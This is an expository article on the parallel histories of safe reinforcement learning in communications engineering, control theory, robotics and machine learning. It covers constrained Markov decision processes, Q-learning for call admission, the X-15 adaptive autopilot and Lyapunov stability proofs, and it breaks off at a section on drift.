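# Safe reinforcement learning in control theory, communications engineering, robotics and machine learning: parallel histories and what joined them

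## What problem do the fields share?

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of systems that learn to act by trial and error while staying within limits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes the results, and shifts towards the actions that turn out well. This is harmless in a board game, but on a telephone network or an aircraft the program can only try actions by carrying them out, and some of them do damage. Communications engineering, control theory, robotics and machine learning have each worked on this problem, largely in their own terms.

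The learner looks different in each field. In communications it may be a program that decides which calls a network link should carry. Brown, Tong and Singh, in *Optimizing admission control while ensuring quality of service in multimedia networks*, trained such a program on a simulated link. Each admitted call earns revenue while it lasts and sends its traffic in bursts. When too many bursts coincide, the link overloads and every customer on it suffers, so they allowed overload at most one thousandth of the time. Reserving each call's peak rate would prevent overload but waste capacity. On their figures, twelve calls of one type would reserve the whole link but use only about a quarter of it on average.

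In control theory, the learner may be an autopilot. *Experimental Flight Testing of a Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (Lee, Spencer and colleagues, 2022) describes one that starts from a standard design with 11 gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to an error. Engineers usually tune these by hand, but Lee and colleagues added a component that learns corrections in flight. In simulation, they halved the gains that hold the aircraft's attitude, and the component restored normal tracking. They then flew the autopilot on a model aircraft, with a human pilot giving the commands at take-off and landing. A bad enough correction in the air could crash the aircraft.

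A robot arm can break itself or whatever it touches. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, had a two-armed mobile robot learn tasks that involve a lot of contact, such as sweeping up trash, in under an hour of practice on the real machine. They point out that most successes in robot learning avoid the risk of damage by doing all the training in an accurate simulator. Machine-learning researchers often work only in simulation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method that makes simulated legged robots fall less often while they learn. A simulated fall uses some computing time and represents an accident that could break a real robot's leg. The paper leaves the move to hardware for future work.

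Communications engineers build the rules by which networks route traffic, admit calls and share bandwidth. They often work under contracts that guarantee bounds on delay, loss and throughput, as Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*. They typically publish in journals such as the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Communications*, where Tong and Brown published *Adaptive call admission control under quality of service constraints* in 2000. Their related paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Call Admission Control and Routing*, appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2002. Control engineers build controllers for physical plants such as aircraft and chemical processes, and publish in the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* and at the Conference on Decision and Control. Machine-learning researchers build general-purpose learning algorithms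 and publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning. Roboticists build arms, vehicles and walking machines, and publish at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation and the Conference on Robot Learning.

Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attribute much of the difference in the fields' habits to whether researchers work with simulators or physical plants. A simulator allows millions of trials, often with no safety limits, and researchers who use one compete on benchmark scores. A physical plant does not allow this, and control engineers expect a new method to come with a proof.

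### One equation in two notations

All four communities can write their problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. The state is everything about the present that bears on what happens next. For the network link, it is the number of calls of each type in progress and whether a call has just arrived or ended. The action is what the learner does, in this case accepting or rejecting a new call. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. Each step yields a reward, here the revenue. A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is the rule that picks an action in each state.

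To compare policies one needs a measure of the long run, and the value function supplies it. The value of state s under policy π is the average total reward from s onwards:

Vπ(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

E stands for the average over chance, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best achievable value V satisfies the Bellman equation:

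V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ ∣ s, a) V(s′) ]

Here p(s′ ∣ s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all states s′. The equation splits future reward into the next reward and the value of the state that follows. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a low-paying call arrives at a nearly full link. Accepting it earns 1 and leads to a state worth 40, while rejecting it earns nothing and leads to a state worth 45. Accepting scores 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37 and rejecting scores 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the best policy rejects the call and keeps the room for a better-paying one.

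Control engineers describe the same process with a function and a disturbance:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

The state is now x, the action is u, k counts the steps, and w collects whatever the engineer cannot command, such as a gust of wind. The two descriptions are equivalent, as Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review written to give the control and learning communities a common vocabulary. Hold x and u fixed, let w vary according to its distribution, and the resulting spread of next states is the transition probability. Control engineers also minimise a cost ℓ where machine-learning researchers maximise a reward, so their Bellman equation reads:

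J(x) = minᵤ E[ ℓ(x, u) + γ J(f(x, u, w)) ]

If there is no disturbance or discount and the number of steps is fixed, this becomes the equation in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026): Vₜ(x) = minᵤ { ℓ(x, u) + Vₜ₊₁(f(x, u)) }.

Authors who write for both sides keep having to print dictionaries. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needed eighteen entries. The main ones are these:

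| Concept | Machine learning | Control |
|---|---|---|
| What acts | agent | controller |
| What it acts on | environment | system, or plant |
| State | s | x |
| Action | a | control input u |
| Decision rule | policy π | feedback law u = μ(x) |
| Dynamics | p(s′ ∣ s, a) | x′ = f(x, u, w) |
| Score for one step | reward r, to maximise | stage cost ℓ, to minimise |
| Score for the long run | value function V | cost-to-go J |

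The notation can mislead readers who move between fields. In control papers, V often denotes a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function used to prove stability. Control engineers minimise J, but in many machine-learning papers J is the quantity to maximise.

Reward and cost differ only in sign, and *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017), a set of course notes, treats them as trivially equivalent. The conventions that usually accompany each matter more, especially discounting. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) works out when discounting stops an optimal policy from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it stands still, or a single cost of 12 to cross a difficult stretch to its goal, after which it incurs none. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, standing still for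 ever costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the optimal policy is never to move. Without discounting, the cost of waiting grows without limit, so the robot crosses.

Writing the disturbance w separately also makes it easier to ask how a controller performs in the worst case. With a transition probability, it is natural to average over possible outcomes. In robust control, engineers instead specify only a bound on the size of w, without giving it a distribution, and require a controller that works for the worst w within that bound.

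### Dynamic programming, with and without a model

Both notations go back to dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. It rests on the principle that every part of an optimal solution must itself be optimal. Value iteration uses this principle to work backwards, starting from a guess at the values and applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing.

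A few cases can be solved by hand. One example is the system x′ = x + u, with a cost of x² + u² per step and no disturbance or discount. Substituting J(x) = Px² into the Bellman equation gives P² = P + 1, so P is about 1.618 and the best control is u ≈ −0.618x, which removes about 62 percent of the remaining deviation at each step. Linear systems of any size with quadratic costs also have a quadratic cost-to-go and a linear optimal controller.

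Most systems are not linear, and tables of values grow fast as variables are added. Vernade and colleagues use a simulated running robot with six joints as their example throughout. Dividing the angle and speed of each joint into ten levels gives 10¹² states. Control engineers usually avoid this problem by assuming structure, for instance that each joint behaves roughly like a damped spring. Reinforcement learning researchers fit an approximate value function or policy to data, nowadays with a neural network.

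Value iteration also needs to know p or f, and here the fields part more seriously. A control engineer typically has the equations from physics and lacks only some of the numbers in them. Reinforcement learning typically assumes no equations at all. Its classic model-free algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it makes the update

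Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where α is a learning rate, the maximum is over the next action a′, and s′ is simply the state that turned up. No probability appears in the formula, because repeated visits do the averaging. The price, for safety, is that the learner discovers that an action is harmful by taking it. With a model, an engineer can compute the harm beforehand.

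Georgiev and colleagues measured a related quantity, the number of actions needed to learn, in small grid mazes. One program explored until it had the whole map and then computed the shortest route; the others used Q-learning. On a representative maze, the map-first program took about 23 times fewer actions than the fastest version of Q-learning, which found the best route from the start but never the correct values for the whole maze. It took about 47 times fewer than the fastest version that reliably found both. That is a large difference when every action carries a risk. But these mazes have no randomness, so a program learns everything about a move by trying it once, which a robot arm pressing on a sponge cannot do.

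Researchers use the labels "model-free" and "model-based" in different ways. Georgiev and colleagues call their program model-free even though it first builds a map, because nobody gave it that map. Brunke and colleagues call reinforcement learning model-based if it builds an explicit model from data. In control, "model-based" usually suggests that the engineer started with a model, but not every control engineer relies on one. The autopilot of Lee and colleagues adjusts its gains from measured data and past commands, without a model of the aircraft. The division is therefore one of habit, but it has consequences, because a safety guarantee can rest only on what one assumes about the system. Methods that assume less can be used in more settings, but researchers can prove less about their safety.

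### Three levels of safety

An MDP includes rewards but not limits. Brunke and colleagues add the limits as a constraint function c(x, u, w), where c ≤ 0 means safe. For a robot arm that must stay at least 10 centimetres from people, c could be 10 minus the distance in centimetres. They distinguish three levels of safety by how strictly the inequality must hold.

At level I the method only encourages the constraint. One way is to permit a violation of size ε and charge for it:

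c(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ ε, with ε ≥ 0 and a penalty l(ε) added to the cost

Another is to limit the expected total over a run of N steps:

E[ Σ c(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ] ≤ d

An MDP with a budget d of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Single steps may break the limit as long as the total stays within the budget on average. Most safe reinforcement learning without a prior model provides this level of safety, as does *SafeExplorer*. The method makes falls rarer, but it relies on a recovery controller that can fail, and it does not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

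Level II asks that the constraint hold with at least a stated probability p:

Pr( c(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ p, for every step k

*X-Safe* (2026), a method that blocks unsafe motions of a robot arm, gives this kind of probabilistic guarantee against collisions if the surroundings hardly move. The formula applies to each step separately, so if p is 0.99 and violations at different steps are independent, a run of 100 steps may avoid violations only about 37 percent of the time.

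Level III drops the probability:

c(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0, for every step k

This is a hard constraint, equivalent to level II with p equal to 1. Methods that guarantee it generally come from control and need a bound on the disturbance or the model error. If a gust exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer applies. Real systems mix the levels. A robot's motor has a maximum torque that no command can exceed, while a penalty may be the only limit on how far the robot strays from the middle of its lane.

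It also matters when the chosen level starts to apply. Brunke and colleagues want safety during learning as well as from the finished policy, but a method can produce a safe finished policy without being safe during learning. Brown and colleagues' call-admission learner started from a policy that accepted every call, estimated from experience which states overloaded the link too often, and ruled those states out as the estimates improved. Its final policy kept to the limit, but on a live network, customers would have experienced the overloads it learned from.

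## How did communications engineers come to learn under constraints?

Network operators' constraints came from their contracts with customers. Altman recalls that telephony, data and cable television long ran on separate networks. All telephone calls needed the same capacity and tolerated the same delay and loss, so deciding which to admit was comparatively simple. Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM) networks carried voice, video and data together, and each session could have its own contract. The contract held as long as the customer's traffic kept to a stated average and peak rate. The operator then wanted to maximize revenue or throughput while meeting all the contracts.

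The theory is older than these contracts. Lazar (1983), in *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium*, proved that a simple rule, the window, maximizes a network's throughput while keeping its average delay below a bound. The sender transmits freely until L packets are unacknowledged, then stops until an acknowledgement comes back. L follows from the delay bound, the speed of the network and the largest load it may admit.

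A single queue shows the trade-off between throughput and delay. Suppose packets arrive at random, at the same average rate as the link can send them, and take random (exponentially distributed) times to send. With a window of L, the link is busy for a fraction L/(L + 1) of the time, and a packet's average time in the system is (L + 1)/2 times the average sending time. If the bound on this delay is 3 sending times, the best window is 5 and the link is busy 83 percent of the time. A window of 6 would raise this to 86 percent, but the delay would be 3.5. If the bound is 3.25, a window of 5 carries less traffic than the bound allows and a window of 6 exceeds the bound, so the best policy is something other than a fixed window.

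### The constrained problem in full

In general, a CMDP adds K cost functions c₁, …, c_K and K limits d₁, …, d_K to an ordinary MDP. With long-run averages, the task is to find the policy that solves:

maximise lim (1/N) E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to lim (1/N) E[ Σ cₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dₖ, for k = 1, …, K

The sums run over the first N steps, and N grows without bound. Some authors use discounted totals instead. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) preferred averages because a communication system handles so many messages in a short time that discounting hardly matters over the system's useful life.

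The policy may use the whole history and may choose actions at random. In an ordinary MDP, neither helps. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that some policy that fixes one action per state is best from every starting state. With constraints, randomising can help, and there may be no policy that meets all the limits.

Beutler and Ross solved the case of one constraint by weighting the cost c with a Lagrange multiplier λ and subtracting it from the reward r. For any fixed λ, maximising the average of r − λc is an ordinary MDP. They showed that the average cost of the resulting policy never rises as λ rises. But it can fall in jumps, and a jump may skip over the limit. At the λ where this happens, two fixed policies achieve the same average of r − λc, one with an average cost slightly over the limit and the other under it. Choosing between them at random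 at each step, with a suitable probability, meets the limit exactly, and no other policy that keeps to the limit achieves a higher average reward, even if it uses the full history. In a note added in proof, Beutler and Ross reported that the random choice is needed in at most one state.

For the queue with a delay bound of 3.25, that state is five packets in the system. The sender always admits a packet when there are fewer than five, admits with probability 5/11 when there are exactly five, and refuses when there are six. The delay is then exactly 3.25, and the link is busy 84.5 percent of the time. Engineers still use the result. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) studies a device with a limit on how often it may transmit, and the device's best policy is again a mixture of at most two fixed policies.

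With several constraints it is easier to drop the policy as the unknown and solve for frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the fraction of steps, in the long run, on which the system is in state s and the controller takes action a. Every average is then a weighted sum of these fractions, and the whole problem becomes a linear program:

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ cₖ(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ dₖ, for k = 1, …, K

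Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ p(s′ ∣ s, a) x(s, a), for every state s′

Σ x(s, a) = 1, and every x(s, a) ≥ 0

The third line requires the system to leave each state as often as it enters it. Once a computer has solved the program, the policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over all actions. In *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) credit this method for finite systems to Derman and to Hordijk and Kallenberg, and extend it to systems with infinitely many states, such as a queue with no maximum length.

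The linear program also limits how much a policy needs to randomise. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, where there are at most as many positive variables as independent binding constraints. With n states, the balance equations and the requirement that the fractions sum to one give n independent constraints, because one balance equation follows from the others. The limits add at most K more, so at most n + K of the fractions are positive. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one positive fraction. That leaves at most K others, so the policy randomises between actions in at most K states. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves this for systems in which every fixed policy settles into a single set of recurring states. For a single constraint, the paper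 also gives a round-robin policy, which takes turns in a fixed order instead of randomising.

A policy can meet a limit on expected average cost even though some runs exceed that limit forever. Suppose a system enters region A or B with equal probability and stays there. In both regions a risky action has a cost of 1 per step, but its reward is 10 in A and only 2 in B, while a safe action has no cost or reward. If the expected average cost may be at most 0.5, the best policy always takes the risky action in A and never in B. A system in A then incurs twice the permitted average cost forever. The policy would not be permissible if the system started in A, so it violates Bellman's principle of optimality. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that this can happen when a system has separate regions of this kind, but not when the limit applies to each run separately.

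### Learning the probabilities

Solving the linear program requires the transition probabilities. In *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains* (1991), Altman and Shwartz dropped this requirement. Their controller estimates the probabilities from observations as it runs, and they gave two adaptive policies that are optimal under the constraints. They applied the method to several queues competing for service in a communication network. A companion paper of the same title (1991) proves that the controller can reach the same optimal cost as one given the probabilities from the start, and that it requires no prior over them.

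The proofs rely on Altman and Shwartz's result, in their paper on frequencies, that a long-run average depends only on the long-run frequency with which the controller chooses each action in each state. The controller can therefore experiment and make mistakes early on, provided that these frequencies eventually settle. This is a serious weakness for safety, because a network could be overloaded for its first million steps and still satisfy the constraint, since those steps have no effect on an average over infinite time. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2023), in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead design learning algorithms for a run of T steps, so that early violations count.

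Lazar's paper and the adaptive control paper both appeared in the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, so at this stage communications and control shared both a journal and their mathematics. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave the theory a unified treatment. It covers problems in which one controller has several objectives, such as low delay, low loss and high throughput, and minimises one cost while bounding the others.

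### Learning which calls to accept

For a real network, the linear program can be too large to write down. Tong and Brown (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning for Call Admission Control and Routing under Quality of Service*, cite a network with four nodes, 12 links and three kinds of service that has more than 10⁴⁵ states. They used Q-learning, which needs no transition probabilities. Earlier researchers had applied it and similar methods to call admission and routing, but without the quality-of-service guarantees.

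Brown and colleagues added the guarantees in a paper for the 1998 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS). Their simulated link has a capacity of 1 and carries two types of call. A type I call sends at a rate of 0.08 for 5 time units on average, then pauses for 15. A type II call sends at 0.2 for 5 units and pauses for 45. Both types last 60 units on average. The reward is 5 for each type I call and 1 for each type II call, but type II calls arrive three times as often.

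If the operator reserves each call's peak rate, five type II calls fill the link. But each call sends only a tenth of the time, and the link overloads only when six or more send at once. By the binomial formula in Tong and Brown's paper, 13 such calls overload the link about 0.09 percent of the time, just under the limit of 0.1 percent. Engineers call this sharing of capacity statistical multiplexing. The learner starts without the formula, so it must learn both which mixes of calls the link can carry and which calls are worth accepting.

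Brown and colleagues gave the learner two tables. One holds the Q-values for revenue, which ordinary Q-learning updates. The other holds an estimate of how often the link is overloaded after each action. When a call arrives, the learner discards any action whose estimated overload exceeds the limit, then picks the remaining action with the highest revenue value. Overload depends only on the mix of calls now on the link, not on the controller's later decisions, so the learner can estimate it by counting overloads, without a Bellman equation. A limit that depended on later decisions would require Q-learning for the second table too.

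The counts are unreliable at first, because overload is rare. Tong and Brown therefore struck out a mix of calls only on strong evidence:

| Visits to the mix | Struck out if overloaded on more than |
|---|---|
| over 200 | 10 percent of visits |
| over 2,000 | 1 percent |
| over 20,000 | 0.1 percent |

The set of allowed states can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing, and the usual convergence proofs for Q-learning then apply to the revenue table. Under these thresholds, however, the learner would normally keep using a mix that overloads the link 0.5 percent of the time, five times the limit, until it had visited that mix 20,000 times.

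Exploration adds to the problem. Tong and Brown calculated that if their link reserved each call's peak rate and accepted every call it had room for, the most common mix of calls would occur almost 200,000 times as often as the rarest. Occasional random actions would hardly ever reach the rare mixes, so they made the learner steer towards the mix it had visited least. For a real network, they recommended training first on recorded traffic with a lot of exploration, then exploring only a little once the controller goes live. If future traffic resembles the recording, most of the bad decisions then happen during training instead of on the live network.

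In the simulations, the learner that had to estimate the overload limits eventually earned as much as one that received them in advance. Brown and colleagues attribute about 15 percent more revenue to statistical multiplexing and about 25 percent more to learning which calls to accept. Together, these raised revenue about 45 percent above that of a policy that reserves each call's peak rate and accepts every call that fits. The gains were similar when the lengths of bursts and pauses followed a Pareto distribution, which makes very long ones more common and which many engineers consider closer to real data traffic. The simulations all used one small link, with calls arriving at steady average rates.

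### Why not simply punish overload?

Brown and colleagues tried several versions of a simpler method, which keeps a single table and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the link overloads. Each version either broke the QoS limit or earned much less. In their appendix, they explain the difficulty using a link that can carry only one call. Rejecting the call earns 0, while accepting it yields a random revenue p and a random measured overload q, which the designer has to combine into one reward f(p, q).

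Q-learning accepts the call exactly when the average of f(p, q) is above 0. The correct rule is to accept it exactly when the average of p is above 0 and the average of q is below the limit. So the designer needs an f that makes the two rules always agree.

Suppose the reward is f = p − Mq, where p is revenue, q is overload and M is the penalty, and the contract limits average overload to 0.001. If a call pays 1, setting M to 1,000 enforces the limit, because the average reward is positive exactly when average overload is below 0.001. If the call pays 5, the same penalty allows overload up to 0.005. Raising M to 5,000 corrects this, but a call that pays 1 is then rejected once overload passes 0.0002, a fifth of what the contract permits. The right penalty therefore depends on the revenue and overload to expect in each state, which the learner was supposed to discover.

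A very large penalty whenever a state breaks the limit would solve the problem if the learner could tell at each step that the state breaks it. The learner usually cannot, because even in most states that break the limit, the typical interval between two calls contains no overload.

Beutler and Ross also build the constraint into the reward as a weighted penalty, and one weight is enough because they limit a single overall average. Brown and colleagues limit the overload in every state separately, so each state may need its own weight. Even a single weight is hard to guess and has to be searched for. Tong and Brown needed one for a fairness rule under which the rejection rates of the two types of call could differ by at most 5 percentage points on average. They found a weight of 80 by repeatedly halving the search range. In a later study of mobile networks, with rewards on a different scale,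 the weight was 157,560.

### From one link to mobile networks

A contract that allows overload one thousandth of the time can mean two things. Tong and Brown considered both in a 2000 paper and added proofs and more detail in 2002. On the conservative reading, every mix of calls that the controller allows must meet the limit. On the aggressive reading, only the average over all the mixes must meet it, as in a CMDP. In their simulation, the aggressive reading earned significantly more and let the controller accept mixes that overload the link up to 3.9 thousandths of the time. Customers who call at the busiest times can therefore face nearly four times the overload rate stated in the contract.

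The fairness rule was harder to handle because whether a rejection is fair depends on how many calls of each type the controller has already rejected. Including these totals in the state makes the number of possible states infinite, so Tong and Brown had to group similar states together. The rule also reduced the gain from learning, since it forced the controller to accept more low-paying calls.

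They then gave each link in a four-node network its own table of values. A new call took the route with the largest total gain across its links, or was turned away if no route offered a gain. This method earned almost 40 percent more than the common practice of trying the direct route first and using a detour only when the direct route was full. The experiment again reserved peak rates, so it tested learned routing but not learned overload limits.

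*Efficient QoS Provisioning for Adaptive Multimedia in Mobile Communication Networks* (Yu, Wong and Leung, 2005) applied the same approach to mobile phones. When a caller moves into a new cell, that cell must find room for the call or drop it, and callers mind a dropped call more than one refused at the start. A controller can also make room by lowering the quality of other calls. Yu and colleagues limited the share of dropped calls to 1 percent and, in some tests, required calls to receive at least 70 percent of their full bandwidth on average. Like Tong and Brown, they removed actions to enforce the limit that depends only on the present state (here, bandwidth) and used a penalty to enforce the one that depends on the past (dropped calls).

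Yu and colleagues trained the controller for 20 million steps on a simulated network of 19 cells. It kept dropped calls below 1 percent at every traffic level tested and earned more revenue than two existing schemes, both of which exceeded 1 percent in heavy traffic. The comparison somewhat favors the learned controller. One of the existing schemes reserves a fixed amount of bandwidth for callers arriving from other cells, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger reserve would have reduced that scheme's dropped calls and lowered its revenue further.

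Neither group used the randomised policies that the theory requires. Both argued that randomising in a few states would add little when a problem has very few constraints and many states.

### Power against delay

In wireless transmission, the operator often wants to save power without delaying data too much. Djonin and Krishnamurthy (2007), in *Q-Learning Algorithms for Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Randomized Monotone Policies*, studied a transmitter with several antennas whose data wait in a buffer. In their formula, the power needed to send a bits per symbol is proportional to (2ᵃ − 1)/γ, where γ is the quality of the channel. Sending 4 bits at once takes 15 units of power, while sending 2 bits twice over the same channel takes only 6. Waiting for a better channel also saves power. Both methods delay the data, so the transmitter minimises average power under a limit on average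 delay.

Djonin and Krishnamurthy keep the randomised policy. They run Q-learning with two values of the Lagrange multiplier and mix the two resulting policies, as Beutler and Ross prescribe. The best policy never sends fewer bits when the buffer is fuller, and they speed up learning by building this restriction into the Q-values. With ten buffer levels and four possible rates, the restriction reduces the number of deterministic policies to consider from over a million to 286.

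Salodkar, Bhorkar and colleagues (2008), in *An on-line learning algorithm for energy efficient delay constrained scheduling*, found another way to learn from less experience. Their algorithm assigns values to the situation just after a decision, before new packets arrive. Sending 4 packets from a queue of 10 and sending 2 from a queue of 8 both leave 6, so the value of a queue of 6 applies to both. The algorithm needs no statistics of the channel or the arrivals, and they proved that it converges to the optimal policy for a single user.

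When several users share one base station, the number of states again becomes a problem. Four users, each with a buffer of 50 packets and eight levels of channel quality, give 25.6 billion states. In *A Stable On-line Algorithm for Energy Efficient Multi-user Scheduling*, Salodkar, Karandikar and Borkar (2009) let each user learn separately what transmission rate to request. The base station then gives each time slot to the user who requests the highest rate. With eight possible rates, a request takes only three bits. A user who is repeatedly passed over builds up a longer queue, requests a higher rate and eventually gets a slot. Each user also has a penalty on delay, which rises when its delay exceeds the limit, and these penalties link the users' separate problems. The computation grows linearly with the number of users instead of exponentially. In simulations of a broadband wireless network,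 the users met their delay limits.

Salodkar and colleagues call their limit on average delay "hard", as Beutler and Ross did with theirs, although a single packet may wait far longer than the limit.

General proofs for Q-learning came later. *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, 2021) presented versions of Q-learning that converge to optimal policies for constrained problems with either discounted or average rewards, and described these as the first known results of this kind. The 2008 convergence proof covers a narrower problem, one user sending packets over one fading channel, but it gave communications engineers a learning algorithm with a guarantee of optimality under a constraint thirteen years earlier.

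## How did control engineers keep adaptive systems stable?

Control engineers began adjusting controllers from live data, first on aircraft, more than thirty years before Altman and Shwartz did so for queues. A fast aircraft responds differently to its control surfaces in thick and thin air, so controller gains that suit one part of a flight can be wrong for another. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe an early remedy, the MIT rule of 1958. The designer specifies a reference model, which calculates how the aircraft should respond to each command. During flight, the rule compares the real response with the calculated one and moves each gain in the direction that reduces the squared difference. This is gradient descent, the method now used to train neural networks. Engineers soon found that the rule could make a system unstable,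 especially when the adjustment lagged behind the error.

### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew above 350,000 feet, where control surfaces have almost no air to act on, and then glided back through the atmosphere. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the adaptive autopilot on one of the three aircraft. A higher gain made the aircraft follow its reference model more closely, but too high a gain made it oscillate. The autopilot therefore raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared, then kept adjusting it to hold the oscillation below a set size. With this method, the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data.

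The autopilot flew 65 times, starting in December 1961. In most phases of flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system on the other two aircraft. It did better in thin air, particularly on re-entry, where its higher gain damped the aircraft's swings earlier. But the small oscillation was an unreliable sign that the gain was right. Electrical noise, turbulence or a sharp command from the pilot could drive the gain down when the aircraft needed high gain. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide an oscillation, and the gain then stayed too high. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and the pitch channel was using all their movement.

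On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the X-15's controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin at about Mach 5 and came out of it into an inverted dive. The adaptive system then went into a sustained oscillation. According to NASA, the loss of damping and control let the aircraft's motions continue until they exceeded its structural limits. The pilot, Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident up to that time in which crew died on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

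The accident had causes besides adaptation. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) points to failures of electrical power and instruments, which affected the pilot's decisions, and to oversights in cockpit interface design.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and with the original controller the simulated aircraft drifted, dived and spun much as the real one had. With a modern adaptive controller, designed around a stability proof, it completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that such a controller would have flown all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely, but the simulation falls far short of supporting that. The 80 percent loss was an assumption, and the simulated aircraft with the original controller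 never recovered from the spin, although Adams did.

### Self-tuning regulators

In industrial plants, engineers more often estimated the system first and then computed a controller from the estimates. Åström and Wittenmark developed this approach, the self-tuning regulator, in the early 1970s. A simple version assumes that the output y follows

yₖ₊₁ = a yₖ + b uₖ + noise

with a and b unknown. After each measurement the regulator updates its estimates â and b̂ by least squares. It then applies u = −(â/b̂)y, which would bring the next output to zero, apart from noise, if the estimates were exact. Treating estimates as if they were the truth in this way is known as certainty equivalence.

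Engineers used adaptive controllers to steer ships through waves and to run paper machines and chemical reactors, and the Swedish firm ASEA sold a self-tuning product called Novatune. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, point out that a self-tuning regulator has the same objective as modern reinforcement learning. Both start with a policy or a model and refine it with the data they collect, often while running.

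It is difficult to prove that such a loop is stable, even when the plant is linear. The control is an estimate multiplied by a measurement, the measurement depends on earlier control, and the estimate depends on both. The combined system is therefore nonlinear, and the standard stability tests for linear systems do not apply.

### A proof by Lyapunov function

From the 1960s onwards, engineers used Lyapunov functions to keep adaptive systems stable. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. It works like the energy of a pendulum, which limits how high the pendulum can swing. For adaptive systems, engineers included both the error in the state and the error in the controller's parameters in the function.

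The method is easiest to see in continuous time with one unknown number:

dx/dt = ax + u

Here x is the deviation from the target and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the deviation grows unless something pushes back. Let the controller apply u = −kx and raise its gain k for as long as any deviation remains:

dk/dt = gx²

The constant g sets the speed of adaptation. Any fixed gain above a would stabilise the system, so choose one for the purposes of the proof, k* = a + 1. The controller never needs to know it. Now take

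V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

and work out how fast V changes:

dV/dt = x(a − k)x + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −x²

The rule for k was chosen so that the changing gain cancels out here. Since V never rises, x and k both stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of x² over all time is at most the starting value of V. Because this integral is finite and x cannot change arbitrarily fast, x must go to zero.

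The gain also settles, but at a value that depends on the starting conditions rather than at k* or any other "true" value, because the two equations keep x² + (k − a)²/g constant. With a = 1, g = 1 and an initial gain of 0, the gain ends at 2.41 if the deviation starts at 1, and at 3.24 if it starts at 2. Both gains stabilize the system, although the controller never identifies a.

The same relation shows that the deviation can grow much larger before the gain is high enough to reduce it. If the deviation starts at 0.1, it first rises to about 1. With slower adaptation, g = 0.01, it rises to 10. The deviation stays bounded, as the proof shows, but it may still grow large enough to wreck an aircraft.

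Annaswamy and Fradkov give the general version, in which the difference from a reference model replaces x. The proof assumes that the equations are right except for some unknown constants, and that some fixed gains would make the system match the reference model. The engineer must also know which way the control pushes. If it pushed the other way in the example, the system would become dx/dt = (a + k)x, and every increase in the gain would make it less stable. When the controller cannot measure every state, the usual proofs assume that the engineer knows more, such as how many derivatives separate the control from the output. They also exclude some systems, including many that first move in the opposite direction to the command. Goodwin and colleagues proved a corresponding result for self-tuning regulators around 1980, under similar assumptions.

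### Drift, and how to stop it

A small constant disturbance d is enough to upset the result:

dx/dt = ax + u + d

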